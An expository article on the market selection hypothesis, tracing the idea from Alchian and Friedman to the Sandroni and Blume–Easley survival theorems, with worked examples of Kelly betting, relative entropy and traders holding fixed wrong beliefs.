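# Market selection and the survival of traders with inaccurate fixed beliefs

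## Traders, beliefs and the claim that markets remove error

The market selection hypothesis is the claim that markets shift wealth to traders with more accurate beliefs, who then set prices. Two people who disagree about the future can bet against each other, and each will want money in the outcomes they think likely. The one with the more accurate probabilities will have more money, on average, in the outcomes that actually occur. According to the argument, if they repeat the bet for long enough, the other becomes too poor to affect prices. The idea is older than the phrase, which Blume and Easley (2008) recall coining after they took up the subject in 1981, as a way to ask whether markets redirect resources towards rational decision-makers. Their recollection appears in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, a survey for a finance handbook.

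The simplest test of the claim is a trader who holds a wrong belief and never revises it. If markets remove error at all, they should remove this trader. Whether they do depends on what people can trade, how patient they are and who their competitors are.

### From firms to investors

The idea that markets remove error began as a defence of the textbook assumption that firms maximise profit. Firms can do this only if they know how cost and revenue change with each extra unit sold. In 1939 Robert Hall and Charles Hitch argued that businessmen instead set prices by a rule of thumb that starts from the full cost of production. According to Levallois (2008), in *One Analogy Can Hide Another*, historians place Armen Alchian's 1950 article near the end of the long controversy that followed. Alchian drew on biology, but Roy Harrod had already suggested in 1939 that a kind of natural selection might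 favour profit-maximising decisions even where entrepreneurs could only grope for them, as HET Website's *The Maximization Debates* recounts.

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, dropped the assumption that firms maximise profit. Under uncertainty every action has a range of possible outcomes, so a firm cannot know in advance which action will be most profitable. Firms survive by making profits, whether through reasoning or by accident. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving. An observer who knows where the petrol is can predict this without assuming that any traveller had foresight.

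Alchian cautioned that selection rewards those who do better than their actual rivals, even if all of them do poorly. Luck also plays a large part. In an illustration he borrowed from the mathematician Émile Borel, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops once both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A firm's survival for a century is therefore weak evidence of skill unless we know how many firms started.

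Stephen Enke (1951) tried to link beating one's rivals to behaving optimally. He argued that where competition is active, only firms that have come close to the optimum, through luck or skill, will survive in the long run, so an economist can predict as if every firm knew how to maximise. Milton Friedman (1953) gave the best-known version of the argument. He held that a business whose conduct happens to match informed maximisation prospers and expands, while any other loses resources and survives only if outsiders keep supplying it. Friedman took this as a reason to accept profit maximisation as a working hypothesis. In their dictionary entry *Market Competition and Selection*, Blume and Easley (2007) point to a limit that Alchian had seen. Selection works only on behaviour that is already present, so it cannot favour profit-maximising firms if there are none.

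Economists extended the argument from firms to investors in the 1960s. Paul Cootner (1964) stated the market selection hypothesis in full. He reasoned that traders who forecast stock prices consistently better than average would accumulate wealth, which would give their forecasts more weight in the market and move the price closer to the true value. Eugene Fama (1965) argued less directly that sophisticated traders, if there are enough of them, will recognise when a price is running above a stock's intrinsic value and trade against the bubble. This leaves open why there should be enough of them, and Cootner's argument that better forecasters accumulate wealth offers an answer. Friedman often gets credit for the investor version as well. Blume and Easley call that attribution incorrect in *The Market Organism* (2006), though their own dictionary entry of the following year lists Friedman beside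 Fama and Cootner.

### Why economists wanted the claim

Economists call a trader rational if their choices fit some set of probabilities and some measure of how much they value each outcome. The probabilities need not be right. Suppose that an event happens in 70 per cent of periods, but everyone in the market believes its probability is 60 per cent. If the total amount available to consume is the same whether or not the event happens, a claim that pays 1 when it happens will always trade at 0.60, ignoring interest, even if every trader plans flawlessly. Blume and Easley's handbook chapter gives the general result that, if traders can hold any beliefs, rationality alone puts almost no restriction on the prices of such claims.

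A theory of prices therefore has to restrict beliefs. The usual restriction is rational expectations, the assumption that every trader who influences prices knows the true probabilities. Blume and Easley ask how all these traders would have come to know them. Learning does not fully answer this question, because a learner starts with a prior opinion about which patterns are possible, and what the learner can discover depends on that opinion. Selection seemed to require a weaker assumption. Only some traders would need to know the truth or be able to learn it. They would accumulate wealth, and in the long run prices would be the same as if everyone had known the truth.

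Tjalling Koopmans objected to this way of arguing in 1957. If selection is the reason for believing in profit maximisation, he argued, economists should postulate the selection process itself rather than the behaviour it implies "in certain circumstances". Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, did so for firms that can grow only by reinvesting their earnings. In their model, firms that fail to maximise profit disappear under reasonable conditions, but ordinary equilibrium theory can still fail to describe the market. As firms grow, output changes, which changes prices and the ranking of firms by profitability. The economy can cycle and waste resources even though every remaining firm maximises profit. So proving that traders with inaccurate beliefs disappear would not by itself prove that prices become accurate.

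Alchian ended by saying that a formal version would have to wait until economists combined economics with the theory of stochastic processes, the mathematics of chance events unfolding over time. Half a century later, Alvaro Sandroni (2000) and Blume and Easley, in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), proved the central theorems for investors. A separate literature argued that "noise traders", who trade on worthless signals, could survive by taking more risk.

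### States, paths and beliefs

One example can illustrate all the exact terms the theorems need. In each period, an event happens with true probability 0.7, regardless of what happened before. Four traders forecast its probability as 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.85, and they never change their forecasts, whatever they observe.

A *state* is what occurs in a single period, here "yes" or "no". A *path* is an infinite sequence of states, such as yes, yes, no, yes, and so on. A *belief* is a probability distribution over whole paths. The 0.6 trader gives the opening "yes, yes, no" a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.144, which after only three periods is still close to the true probability of 0.147. The 0.5 trader gives it 0.125 and the 0.85 trader about 0.108.

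A belief over paths can allow for learning. Someone who thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.85 starts with a forecast of 0.675 and raises it to about 0.72 after a single "yes". The forecast changes, but it follows from the same belief over paths throughout. The four traders in the example are a special case because they believe that past outcomes carry no information about future ones.

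### What people trade and what they want

An *Arrow security*, named after the economist Kenneth Arrow, pays one unit if a specified state occurs next period and nothing otherwise. If the "yes" security costs 0.65, the trader who gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 thinks it is underpriced and the trader who gives it 0.6 thinks it is overpriced, so they have a reason to trade.

A market is *complete* when traders can bet on every state at every date. Real markets seldom list Arrow securities, but traders can combine other assets to get the same payoffs. For example, a share might pay 3 after "yes" and 1 after "no", while a bond pays 1 either way. Someone who buys half a share and sells half a bond receives 1 after "yes" and nothing after "no", the same as the "yes" security pays. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) uses this equivalence to analyse any complete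 set of assets as if people traded Arrow securities directly. With the bond alone, the market would be incomplete, and the 0.5 and 0.85 traders could not bet against each other.

Traders also differ in patience. The *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much a trader values next period's consumption relative to today's. Consumption ten periods away counts for about 60 per cent as much as consumption today if the discount factor is 0.95, and about 35 per cent if it is 0.90. Traders with higher discount factors tend to save more, which can matter as much to their survival as good forecasting does.

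*Logarithmic utility* means that a trader values consumption by its logarithm, so going from 1 to 2 is worth as much as going from 100 to 200. Such a trader is indifferent to a fair coin toss that either doubles or halves what they have, even though the toss would make them 25 per cent richer on average. They never risk ending with nothing, because the logarithm falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Much of the literature begins with this case because its arithmetic is simple.

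### Measuring how wrong a belief is

The distance between 0.6 and 0.7 is a poor guide to what the mistake costs. The measure that the theorems use is *relative entropy*, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence: the average log-likelihood that a belief loses per period against the truth. For a trader who puts the event at b, it is

0.7 × ln(0.7 / b) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 / (1 − b)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. With more than two states there is one such term for each state. The result is zero if b is 0.7 and positive for every other b.

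The 0.85 trader overestimates the probability of "yes", which is really 0.7, and so gains ln(0.85/0.7), about 0.194, in each "yes" period. In a "no" period, the trader loses ln 2, about 0.693, because they gave that outcome half its true probability. Since "yes" occurs seven times in ten, the trader loses 0.072 per period on average.

| Forecast of "yes" | Relative entropy | How many times likelier 70 "yes" in 100 periods is under the truth |
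|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.082 | about 3,700 |
| 0.6 | 0.022 | about 9 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 0.072 | about 1,300 |

Errors of equal size can have different relative entropies. If the true probability is 0.7, forecasts of 0.55 and 0.85 are equally far off, but their relative entropies are about 0.047 and 0.072. Overconfidence is the worse error in this example because it leaves too little probability for the outcome that the trader thinks unlikely. A trader who is certain of "yes" has infinite relative entropy, and the first "no" proves them wrong. Blume and Easley exclude such traders from their models, since they could not survive anyway.

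The traders in the table also resemble the runners in Alchian's race. When the 0.7 trader is present, the other three lose. Without that trader, the market selects the 0.6 trader, whose belief is wrong but less so than those of the other two.

A price can be accurate even if selection has not taken place. If the 0.5 trader and the 0.85 trader have equal influence, a price halfway between their forecasts is 0.675, which is closer to the true value of 0.7 than either forecast. In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley call this balancing. They distinguish it from selection and from learning, in which traders infer from prices what others know. The four traders in the example do not learn from prices, so only balancing and selection can move the price towards 0.7.

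### Vanishing and surviving

A trader *vanishes* if their share of wealth or consumption converges to zero with probability one. "With probability one" allows for exceptions that are conceivable but have probability zero, such as the path on which the event never happens. Because the definition concerns only the limit, a trader can vanish and still have something left at every date, as does someone whose share halves each year.

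To *survive* usually means not to vanish, but authors define it differently. In their handbook chapter, Blume and Easley count a trader as a survivor on a path if the trader's consumption does not converge to zero on that path. This includes "negligible" survivors, who return to a given share of consumption again and again, but in a fraction of periods that shrinks to zero. Easley and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires that with probability one the trader's share of wealth stays above some fixed positive level in the long run.

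A trader's share may keep recovering to one half but fall in between to a tenth, later to a hundredth, and later still to a thousandth. If this pattern continues, the trader survives by the handbook's definition but not by the stricter one, because the share eventually falls below any positive floor. The trader does not vanish by either definition, because the share never converges to zero.

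## How betting moves wealth to the better forecaster

The simplest model in which selection works has two states, an Arrow security for each, and traders who share a discount factor and have logarithmic utility. Blume and Easley use it as the leading example in their handbook chapter. The total amount available to consume never changes, so prices depend only on traders' beliefs and wealth. Wealth includes the market value of all future income. Traders can sell claims on that income, so a trader who keeps losing eventually pledges nearly all of it to others.

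### One round of trade

Each trader has logarithmic utility and a discount factor of 0.95, so they consume 5 per cent of their wealth every period, whatever the prices are, and invest the rest in proportion to their beliefs. The 0.6 trader puts 60 per cent of the investment into the "yes" security and 40 per cent into the "no".

To see why, let b be the trader's probability of "yes", a the fraction they invest in "yes", and q the price of the "yes" security. Leaving interest aside, the "no" security costs 1 − q. Each unit of wealth invested becomes a/q after "yes" and (1 − a)/(1 − q) after "no", so the trader chooses a to maximise

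b × ln(a / q) + (1 − b) × ln((1 − a) / (1 − q)).

The logarithm of a quotient is a difference of logarithms, so the prices appear only in terms that the trader's choice cannot affect. The remaining part, b ln a + (1 − b) ln(1 − a), is highest when a equals b.

At a price of 0.65, someone who wants no risk would put 65 per cent of their money into "yes" and 35 per cent into "no", and would get the same payoff either way. The 0.6 trader thinks that price is too high and, compared with the riskless position, is betting on "no", even though most of their money is in "yes".

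Suppose the 0.6 trader and the 0.7 trader each have 100 to invest. Together they put 130 into "yes" and 70 into "no". Whichever state occurs, its security has to pay out the whole 200, so the price of "yes" is 130/200, or 0.65. By the same reasoning, the price with any number of traders is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. If the 0.7 trader had three times as much wealth as the 0.6 trader, the price would be 0.675.

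At a price of 0.65, the 0.6 trader's 60 buys about 92.3 "yes" securities and the 0.7 trader's 70 buys about 107.7. After a "yes", their wealth is therefore in the ratio 6 to 7, the same as the probabilities they gave to "yes". After a "no", the 0.6 trader has about 114.3 and the 0.7 trader about 85.7, a ratio of 4 to 3, which matches the probabilities they gave to "no". The price doesn't affect these ratios because both traders pay the same price. Consumption doesn't affect them either, because both traders consume the same fraction of their wealth.

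### Kelly's gambler

The proportional rule came from communication engineering. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who receives the results of baseball games over a private wire while it is still possible to bet on them. The wire sometimes transmits the wrong result. Suppose it is right 70 per cent of the time and the bets pay even money. Betting everything on every game maximises the gambler's expected capital, but the first error leaves them with nothing. If they instead bet a fraction f of their capital each time, the logarithm of their capital grows on average by

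0.7 × ln(1 + f) + 0.3 × ln(1 − f)

per bet. This is highest when f is 0.4. Betting 40 per cent of one's capital at even money is equivalent to putting 70 per cent on the result the wire reports and 30 per cent on the other, since 30 per cent on each side cancels out.

The growth rate is then about 0.082 per bet, which multiplies the gambler's capital by about 3,700 over 100 bets if the wire is right in 70 of them. This rate equals the relative entropy of a 0.5 forecast when the true probability is 0.7. Even-money odds correspond to a price of 0.5, so the growth rate measures how wrong the odds are.

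In the lectures *Wealth Dynamics in Competitive Markets*, Blume (2011) considers a gambler who makes 50 even-money bets, each with a two-thirds chance of winning. Staking everything each time multiplies expected wealth by about 1.8 million, but the gambler ends with nothing unless all 50 bets win, which has a probability of about 1.6 in a billion. Staking a third of current wealth each time multiplies wealth by about 17 if the gambler wins two-thirds of the bets.

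Kelly wrote that maximising the expected logarithm of capital had nothing to do with how the gambler values money. He used the logarithm because each bet multiplies the gambler's capital by some factor, so the logarithms of these factors add up, and the law of large numbers applies to sums. This reasoning holds only if the gambler reinvests his winnings. If his wife let him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings, Kelly noted, he should maximise his expected winnings instead.

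Kelly also found that if the bookmaker takes no cut, the gambler should ignore the posted odds when dividing their capital. With a cut, offsetting bets on opposite sides lose money, so the best stakes depend on the odds.

Kelly had compared the rule only with other fixed ways of dividing one's capital. Breiman's 1961 paper *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* extended the comparison to strategies that respond to past results in any way. If a rival starts with the same capital as the growth-maximising gambler, the ratio of the rival's capital to the gambler's converges to a finite limit whose expected value is at most one. If the rival's shortfalls in expected growth add up without bound, this ratio tends to zero.

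Kelly and Breiman assumed that someone outside the model sets the odds, so their gambler can grow rich without limit. In a market, the 0.7 trader wins money from the other traders. As those traders lose their wealth, the price approaches 0.7 and there is less left to win.

### How fast the wealth moves

Multiplying the one-period ratios together gives the relative wealth of two traders at any date. If they believe a and b, and "yes" has occurred n times in t periods, the ratio of their wealth is

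initial ratio × (a / b)^n × ((1 − a) / (1 − b))^(t − n).

Apart from the initial ratio, this is the likelihood ratio a statistician would use to compare the hypotheses "the probability is a" and "the probability is b" on the same data.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum with one term per period. By the law of large numbers, the fraction of "yes" periods approaches 0.7, so the average change in log relative wealth approaches

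0.7 × ln(a / b) + 0.3 × ln((1 − a) / (1 − b)).

This rate equals the relative entropy of b minus that of a. The trader whose belief has the lower relative entropy gains on the other at this rate, and the other's share of wealth converges to zero with probability one. The rate is 0.022 per period for the 0.6 trader against the 0.7 trader, and 0.082 for the 0.5 trader against the 0.7 trader. If traders save different fractions of their wealth, those fractions also affect the rate, which leads to the survival index.

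Suppose the 0.7 trader bets against a single opponent with the same starting wealth, and "yes" occurs in exactly 70 of the first 100 periods. If the opponent is the 0.6 trader, that trader would then hold about 10 per cent of their combined wealth. The 0.5 trader would hold about 0.03 per cent. The number of "yes" periods varies, with a standard deviation of about 4.6, so counts of 65 and 75 are not unusual.

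| "Yes" periods in 100 | Share of the 0.5 trader | Share of the 0.6 trader | Share of the 0.85 trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 1.8% | 51% | under 0.001% |
| 70 | 0.03% | 10% | 0.07% |
| 75 | 0.0004% | 1.3% | 5.9% |

*Each column gives the share of one trader against the 0.7 trader alone, from equal starting wealth.*

After 100 periods, the 0.6 trader is slightly ahead of the trader who knows the truth if "yes" has occurred 65 times, five fewer than expected. The chance of 65 or fewer is about 16 per cent. The 0.5 trader is ahead of the trader who knows the truth only if "yes" has occurred 60 times or fewer, which has a chance of about 2 per cent.

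Luck matters less over time because the expected change in the log of the 0.6 trader's relative wealth grows in size in proportion to the number of periods, while its standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. After 100 periods, the expected change is −2.2 and the standard deviation is 2.0. After 1,000 periods, they are −21.6 and 6.4, so the chance that the 0.6 trader is still ahead is below one in a thousand.

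The 0.6 trader sees no reason to stop betting. By their own probabilities, they should gain about 0.023 per period on the 0.7 trader, and they blame every loss on bad luck.

### The market as a Bayesian

Someone who thinks the true probability is either 0.6 or 0.7, and finds both equally likely, forecasts 0.65. After a "yes", Bayes' rule lowers the weight they put on 0.6 from 50 per cent to about 46 per cent. In the market with the 0.6 and 0.7 traders, a "yes" also lowers the 0.6 trader's share of wealth from 50 per cent to about 46 per cent.

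The two calculations are identical for any number of periods and traders. Each trader corresponds to a hypothesis, their share of wealth to its probability, and the price to the forecast a Bayesian would make by averaging over the hypotheses. So the price moves as if someone were learning from the data, although every trader has a fixed forecast.

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, simulated a prediction market with 100 traders who all followed Kelly's rule. The traders started with equal wealth, and each had a fixed belief about the probability of an event, drawn at random between 0 and 1. The true probability was 0.5. In one run, the event happened in 10 of the first 15 periods, and traders with beliefs near two-thirds were then the wealthiest. The distribution of wealth across beliefs almost perfectly matched the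 posterior of a Bayesian who initially considered every probability equally likely. Over 150 periods, the price stayed very close to the frequency of the event so far.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also found that if only some traders follow Kelly's rule, wealth still moves among those traders according to Bayes' rule. This is because the price cancels when one compares two Kelly bettors' results after one round, so other traders' influence on the price doesn't affect the two bettors' relative wealth.

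In this correspondence, the initial distribution of wealth acts as the prior, and it need not reflect evidence. A large inheritance has the same effect on the price as a strong prior opinion. Selection can only move wealth among beliefs that traders already hold, just as a Bayesian never comes to believe a hypothesis they gave zero probability at the start.

### When nobody is right

Suppose only the 0.6 trader and the 0.85 trader are in the market, with equal wealth. The price starts at 0.725, close to the true value of 0.7, because their errors largely cancel. But the 0.85 trader's belief has the higher relative entropy, 0.072 against 0.022, so the 0.6 trader gains about 0.05 per period in log relative wealth. After 100 periods, with the event occurring in 70 of them, the 0.6 trader has more than 99 per cent of the wealth and the price is about 0.602.

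As the price falls, it is exactly right when the 0.6 trader holds 60 per cent of the wealth. It then keeps falling because the 0.6 trader continues to win. In the long run it settles at 0.6, four times as far from the truth as where it started. Measured by relative entropy, the error grows by a larger factor, from about 0.0015 to 0.022.

*Market Selection and Asset Pricing* concludes that, in this model, if one trader's belief is closer to the truth than all others, the price converges to that belief, even if it is wrong. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* describes this process as a loss, because a market that selects the single most accurate trader loses the accuracy that comes from balancing opposite biases. The loss can be substantial where errors cancel. Beygelzimer and colleagues mention an online forecasting contest, ProbabilitySports, in which the plain average of all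 forecasts beat 99.7 per cent of the participants.

### A limit on the market's total loss

The results so far assume that the event has a constant true probability. Beygelzimer and colleagues also give a guarantee that needs no assumption about how outcomes arise. They score a forecast by its log loss, which is ln(1/p) if the forecast gave probability p to what happened. A price of 0.65 has a loss of about 0.43 after a "yes" and 1.05 after a "no". They prove that the market's total loss never exceeds any trader i's by more than ln(1/wᵢ), where wᵢ is the trader's initial share of wealth.

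The proof follows from the fact that betting only moves wealth around. Each period multiplies a trader's share by the probability they gave to what happened, divided by the price of that outcome. Over many periods, the share therefore becomes

wᵢ × exp(market's total loss − trader i's total loss).

No share can exceed 1, so the difference between the two losses cannot exceed ln(1/wᵢ).

If the four traders in the running example each start with a quarter of the wealth, the market's total loss exceeds the best trader's by at most ln 4, or about 1.39, however long they trade. If the best forecaster starts with only a millionth of the wealth, the limit is 13.8. These limits hold even if the traders change their forecasts and an adversary who knows everyone's beliefs chooses the outcomes.

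Shares always add up to one, so at least one trader's share is no smaller than it was at the start, and that trader's total loss is no larger than the market's. The market therefore can't forecast better than its best trader over the whole record, although nobody knows in advance who that will be.

A market can satisfy the guarantee and still forecast poorly. With only the 0.6 and 0.85 traders, and 70 occurrences in 100 periods, the market's total loss is about 2.85 above that of the true probability, but only 0.69 above that of the 0.6 trader. A forecaster who announced the opening price of 0.725 every period would have had a total loss about 0.15 above that of the true probability.

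### Selection among investment rules

All traders so far have had logarithmic utility, so we can read their beliefs directly from their investments. Blume and Easley's *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992), which they summarise in their dictionary entry, examines what happens when people invest by other rules. A rule specifies what fraction of wealth to save and how to divide the savings among Arrow securities after each possible history. The rule need not come from maximising utility or any other objective.

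They found that the market selects the rule under which a trader's share of wealth has the highest expected growth rate. If everyone saves the same fraction, that rule is to divide savings according to the true probabilities, as a trader with logarithmic utility and correct beliefs would. If exactly one trader follows it, that trader eventually owns everything, and prices become what they would be if that trader were alone in the market.

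Rabah Amir and colleagues (2005) later obtained a similar result for assets with more general payoffs. They showed that, among rules that do not respond to current prices, dividing one's wealth according to the assets' expected relative payoffs drives out the others, provided that none of the others also comes to hold the whole market.

A trader with correct beliefs who plans flawlessly can still invest by a different rule. Suppose someone knows the probability is 0.7 but values consumption c at c^(2/3) instead of its logarithm, which makes them more willing to take risks. Nearly all the other wealth belongs to an investor who puts 60 per cent into "yes" out of habit, so the price is about 0.6. The well-informed trader recognises that "yes" is underpriced and puts about 85 per cent of their savings into it to maximise expected utility for the next period. They therefore invest like the 0.85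 trader with logarithmic utility, and lose to the habitual investor at the same rate of about 0.05 per period.

The outcome depends on how much of the total wealth the well-informed trader starts with. If it is more than about a quarter, their bets would move the price far enough towards 0.7 to make "yes" less of a bargain. They would then bet less aggressively and tend to gain on the habitual investor.

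Preferences can also compensate for a wrong belief. At a price of 0.6, a trader with the same taste for risk who believed the probability to be about 0.635 would put 70 per cent of their wealth into "yes", which is the best division for growth. They would gain wealth relative to the trader who knows the truth, because their underestimate of the probability offsets their appetite for risk.

When all traders save at the same rate, survival depends on how they invest, and accurate beliefs reliably lead to the investment rule that survives only when utility is logarithmic. Traders in the 1992 model can't choose how much to save. In the later theorems of Sandroni and of Blume and Easley, they can, and under the conditions of those theorems their attitudes to risk no longer affect who survives.

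## Who survives in a complete market

In *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000), Sandroni proved that among equally patient traders who choose how much to save, those who predict accurately prosper and the others vanish. Blume and Easley (2006) extended the result to a much wider class of economies, in which only discount factors and beliefs determine who survives.

### The theorems and their premises

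Sandroni's traders own shares in a fixed set of assets, and the dividends are all there is to consume. Beker's (2016) lecture slides, *Asset Prices, Market Selection and Belief Heterogeneity*, set out the main propositions. If all traders have the same discount factor and at least one of them eventually makes accurate predictions, then every trader who does so survives and everyone else vanishes. A trader eventually makes accurate predictions if the trader's probabilities for all future events, however distant, converge to the true ones.

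If nobody predicts accurately, or if discount factors differ, Sandroni ranks traders by the logarithm of their discount factor minus the average relative entropy of their forecasts. For traders with fixed forecasts, this is what Blume and Easley call the *survival index*:

survival index = ln(discount factor) − relative entropy of the belief.

A trader whose index is lower than someone else's vanishes.

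Blume and Easley's version applies to any *Pareto-optimal* allocation. An allocation is Pareto-optimal if no redistribution of consumption across traders, dates and states would make one trader better off without making another worse off, when each trader judges by their own beliefs. Trade always produces such an allocation in a complete market and sometimes does in an incomplete one.

The theorem for fixed forecasts has these premises:

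- There are finitely many traders, and they live for ever.
- The market is complete, or the allocation is Pareto-optimal for some other reason.
- The total amount available to consume always stays between two fixed positive numbers.
- Each trader maximises expected utility, using some probability distribution over paths.
- Utility adds up over time, with each period weighted by a constant discount factor.
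- Extra consumption is always worth something, but it is worth less the more a trader already has, and its value grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.
- No trader gives zero probability to something that can happen.

The conclusion can fail when markets are incomplete, when the economy grows or shrinks without limit, or when preferences are not additive over time. According to *Market selection in large economies* (Massari, 2019), it can also fail when traders hold infinitely many different beliefs, and luck can then decide who survives.

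### The proof

A Pareto-optimal allocation maximises some weighted sum of the traders' expected utilities. Let λᵢ be the weight on trader i, βᵢ the trader's discount factor, and pᵢ(h) the probability the trader gave at the start to the history h, which is everything that has happened up to date t. *Marginal utility*, written uᵢ′, is the value of a little extra consumption to someone who already consumes cᵢ. At every history, the product

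λᵢ × βᵢ^t × pᵢ(h) × uᵢ′(cᵢ)

must be the same for all traders. If it were higher for one trader than for another, moving a little consumption to that trader would raise the weighted sum. The premise about consumption near zero matters here, because it ensures that every trader consumes something at every date, so there is always something to move.

Dividing trader i's marginal utility by trader j's gives

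uᵢ′(cᵢ) / uⱼ′(cⱼ) = (λⱼ / λᵢ) × (βⱼ / βᵢ)^t × pⱼ(h) / pᵢ(h).

The right-hand side contains the constant weights, the discount factors and the likelihood ratio of the two beliefs. Let i be the 0.6 trader and j the 0.7 trader, with equal weights and discount factors. If "yes" occurs 70 times in 100 periods, the 0.6 trader's marginal utility is about 8.7 times the 0.7 trader's. If it occurs 700 times in 1,000 periods, the ratio is about 2.4 billion.

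The next step is to take logarithms and divide by the number of periods, so the weights matter less as the number of periods grows. By the law of large numbers, the frequency of each state approaches its true probability, so the expression converges to trader j's survival index minus trader i's. If j has the higher index, the ratio of marginal utilities grows without limit.

The denominator of this ratio, trader j's marginal utility, always stays above some fixed positive amount, because trader j can never consume more than the total, which has an upper bound. Since the ratio grows without limit, trader i's marginal utility must too, and this happens only if trader i's consumption converges to zero. In Sandroni's economy, a trader's consumption converges to zero exactly when their wealth does, so either can be used to define vanishing.

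The lower bound on total consumption rules out the trivial case in which the total shrinks to zero. Every trader's consumption would then shrink to zero too, even that of a trader who kept half of the total.

Blume and Easley explain intuitively why traders agree to this. The 0.6 trader is certain that "yes" will occur in 60 per cent of periods in the long run, and the 0.7 trader is certain of 70 per cent. Each considers the paths on which the other is right impossible, and will gladly give up consumption on them in exchange for more on other paths. A complete market lets them make this trade, and the path that occurs is one on which the 0.6 trader has sold everything.

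### Why attitude to risk drops out

Utility functions appear only on the left-hand side of the equation. They determine how much a trader consumes at a given marginal utility, but they do not affect whether the right-hand side grows without limit.

The economic reason is that traders can adjust their saving. The well-informed trader who values consumption c at c^(2/3) lost to the habitual investor when both saved at the same rate. This time, nearly all the other wealth belongs to a trader with logarithmic utility and a forecast of 0.6, and both traders have a discount factor of 0.85. If the price, ignoring interest, stayed at 0.6, the well-informed trader would still lose 0.05 per period from betting aggressively. But because "yes" looks like a bargain to them, they would save about 95 per cent of their wealth each period, while the other trader saves 85 per cent. The extra saving is worth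 about 0.115 per period, so the well-informed trader's net gain is about 0.065 per period.

A more cautious trader who knows the truth also gains. With utility −1/c², they would put about 63 per cent of their savings into "yes" and save slightly less than 85 per cent of their wealth. They gain about 0.007 per period because the better division of their savings outweighs the lower saving rate. In these examples, a trader's attitude to risk changes the size of the gain but does not turn it into a loss.

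*Markets with heterogeneous beliefs* (Massari, 2017) showed that attitude to risk can also change the ranking among traders who all vanish. Suppose that the 0.6 trader has logarithmic utility, the 0.85 trader has the much more cautious utility −1/c⁴, and both have the same discount factor. If they are alone, the 0.6 trader takes over. If an equally patient 0.7 trader joins them, that trader comes to dominate. The logarithm of the 0.6 trader's consumption then falls by about 0.022 per period. The logarithm of the 0.85 trader's consumption falls by only about 0.014, which is that trader's relative entropy of 0.072 divided by five. Although both vanish, the ratio of the 0.85 trader's wealth to the 0.6 trader's grows without limit.

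### Patience against accuracy

The survival index puts patience and accuracy on the same scale. A trader with correct beliefs and a discount factor of 0.95 has an index of ln 0.95, or about −0.0513. The 0.6 trader's relative entropy is 0.0216, so with the same discount factor their index is −0.0729 and they vanish. With a discount factor of 0.98, their index is −0.0418, and the trader who knows the truth vanishes. The indices are equal when the 0.6 trader's discount factor is

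0.95 × e^0.0216, or about 0.971.

With logarithmic utility, the correct trader consumes 5 per cent of their wealth each period, while the 0.6 trader with a discount factor of 0.98 consumes 2 per cent. The correct trader gains about 0.022 per period through better bets but loses about 0.031 through higher consumption. They foresee their ruin but still choose to consume at this rate because they value consumption now so much more than consumption later.

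| Forecast of "yes" | Needed against a correct trader at 0.90 | Needed against a correct trader at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | above 0.920 | above 0.971 |
| 0.85 | above 0.967 | impossible |
| 0.5 | above 0.977 | impossible |

*The discount factor that a trader with a wrong forecast needs in order to take over from a trader who knows the true probability of 0.7.*

Patience can offset only a limited amount of error, because a discount factor must be below 1. Against a correct trader with a discount factor of 0.95, a trader whose discount factor is almost 1 vanishes if the relative entropy of the true probabilities with respect to their beliefs is above 0.0513. For an event with a true probability of 0.7, this trader can survive only with a forecast between about 0.54 and 0.83.

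This range depends on how often people bet. If the correct trader's discount factor is 0.95 per year and the event can happen every day, the discount factor per bet is about 0.99986. A trader with a wrong forecast can then survive by being more patient only if the forecast is within about 0.008 of the true probability. Patience therefore helps traders with wrong beliefs survive mainly when bets are infrequent.

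### What prices converge to

If one trader has the highest index and the total available to consume is constant, the price of each Arrow security converges to that trader's probability for the outcome multiplied by their discount factor. In the market where the correct trader has a discount factor of 0.95 and the trader who gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 has a discount factor of 0.98, the price of "yes" converges to 0.6 × 0.98 = 0.588 and the price of "no" to 0.4 × 0.98 = 0.392. A claim to one unit next period, whatever happens, converges to the sum of these prices, 0.98, so the dominant trader's patience also sets the interest rate.

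When the 0.6 trader faced only the 0.85 trader, the price settled at 0.6 because neither knew the true probability. Here one trader knows it and bets on it at every date, but the price still settles at 0.6. If discount factors are equal and any trader has correct beliefs, everyone whose forecast is wrong has a lower index, and the price converges to 0.7.

If total consumption varies with the state, prices need not equal probabilities even when everyone knows the true probabilities. Suppose there is twice as much to consume after "yes" as after "no". Traders with logarithmic utility and correct beliefs would then price "yes" at about 0.54, ignoring interest, because a unit of consumption is worth less when there is more to consume. Blume and Easley assume a constant total when they discuss prices so that "correct price" has a clear meaning.

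### Beyond independent draws

The proof uses independence only to work out what the likelihood ratio does in the long run. If past states affect future ones, or if traders change their forecasts, the equation for marginal utilities still holds. Trader i vanishes on any path where

(βᵢ / βⱼ)^t × pᵢ(h) / pⱼ(h)

converges to zero for some rival j. Trader i survives if, against every rival, this ratio stays above some positive number. With equal discount factors, only the likelihood ratio remains.

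Suppose the probability of "yes" is 0.85 after a "yes" and 0.35 after a "no", so that "yes" still occurs in 70 per cent of periods in the long run. For such processes, Blume and Easley compute the relative entropy separately after each state and average the results according to how often each state occurs. The 0.7 trader has the long-run frequency exactly right but loses about 0.121 per period against someone who knows these probabilities, more than the 0.5 trader loses when draws are independent. A rival who forecasts 0.8 after a "yes" and 0.4 after a "no" expects a long-run frequency of only about 67 per cent but loses less than 0.008 per period, so the 0.7 trader vanishes if the two are equally patient.

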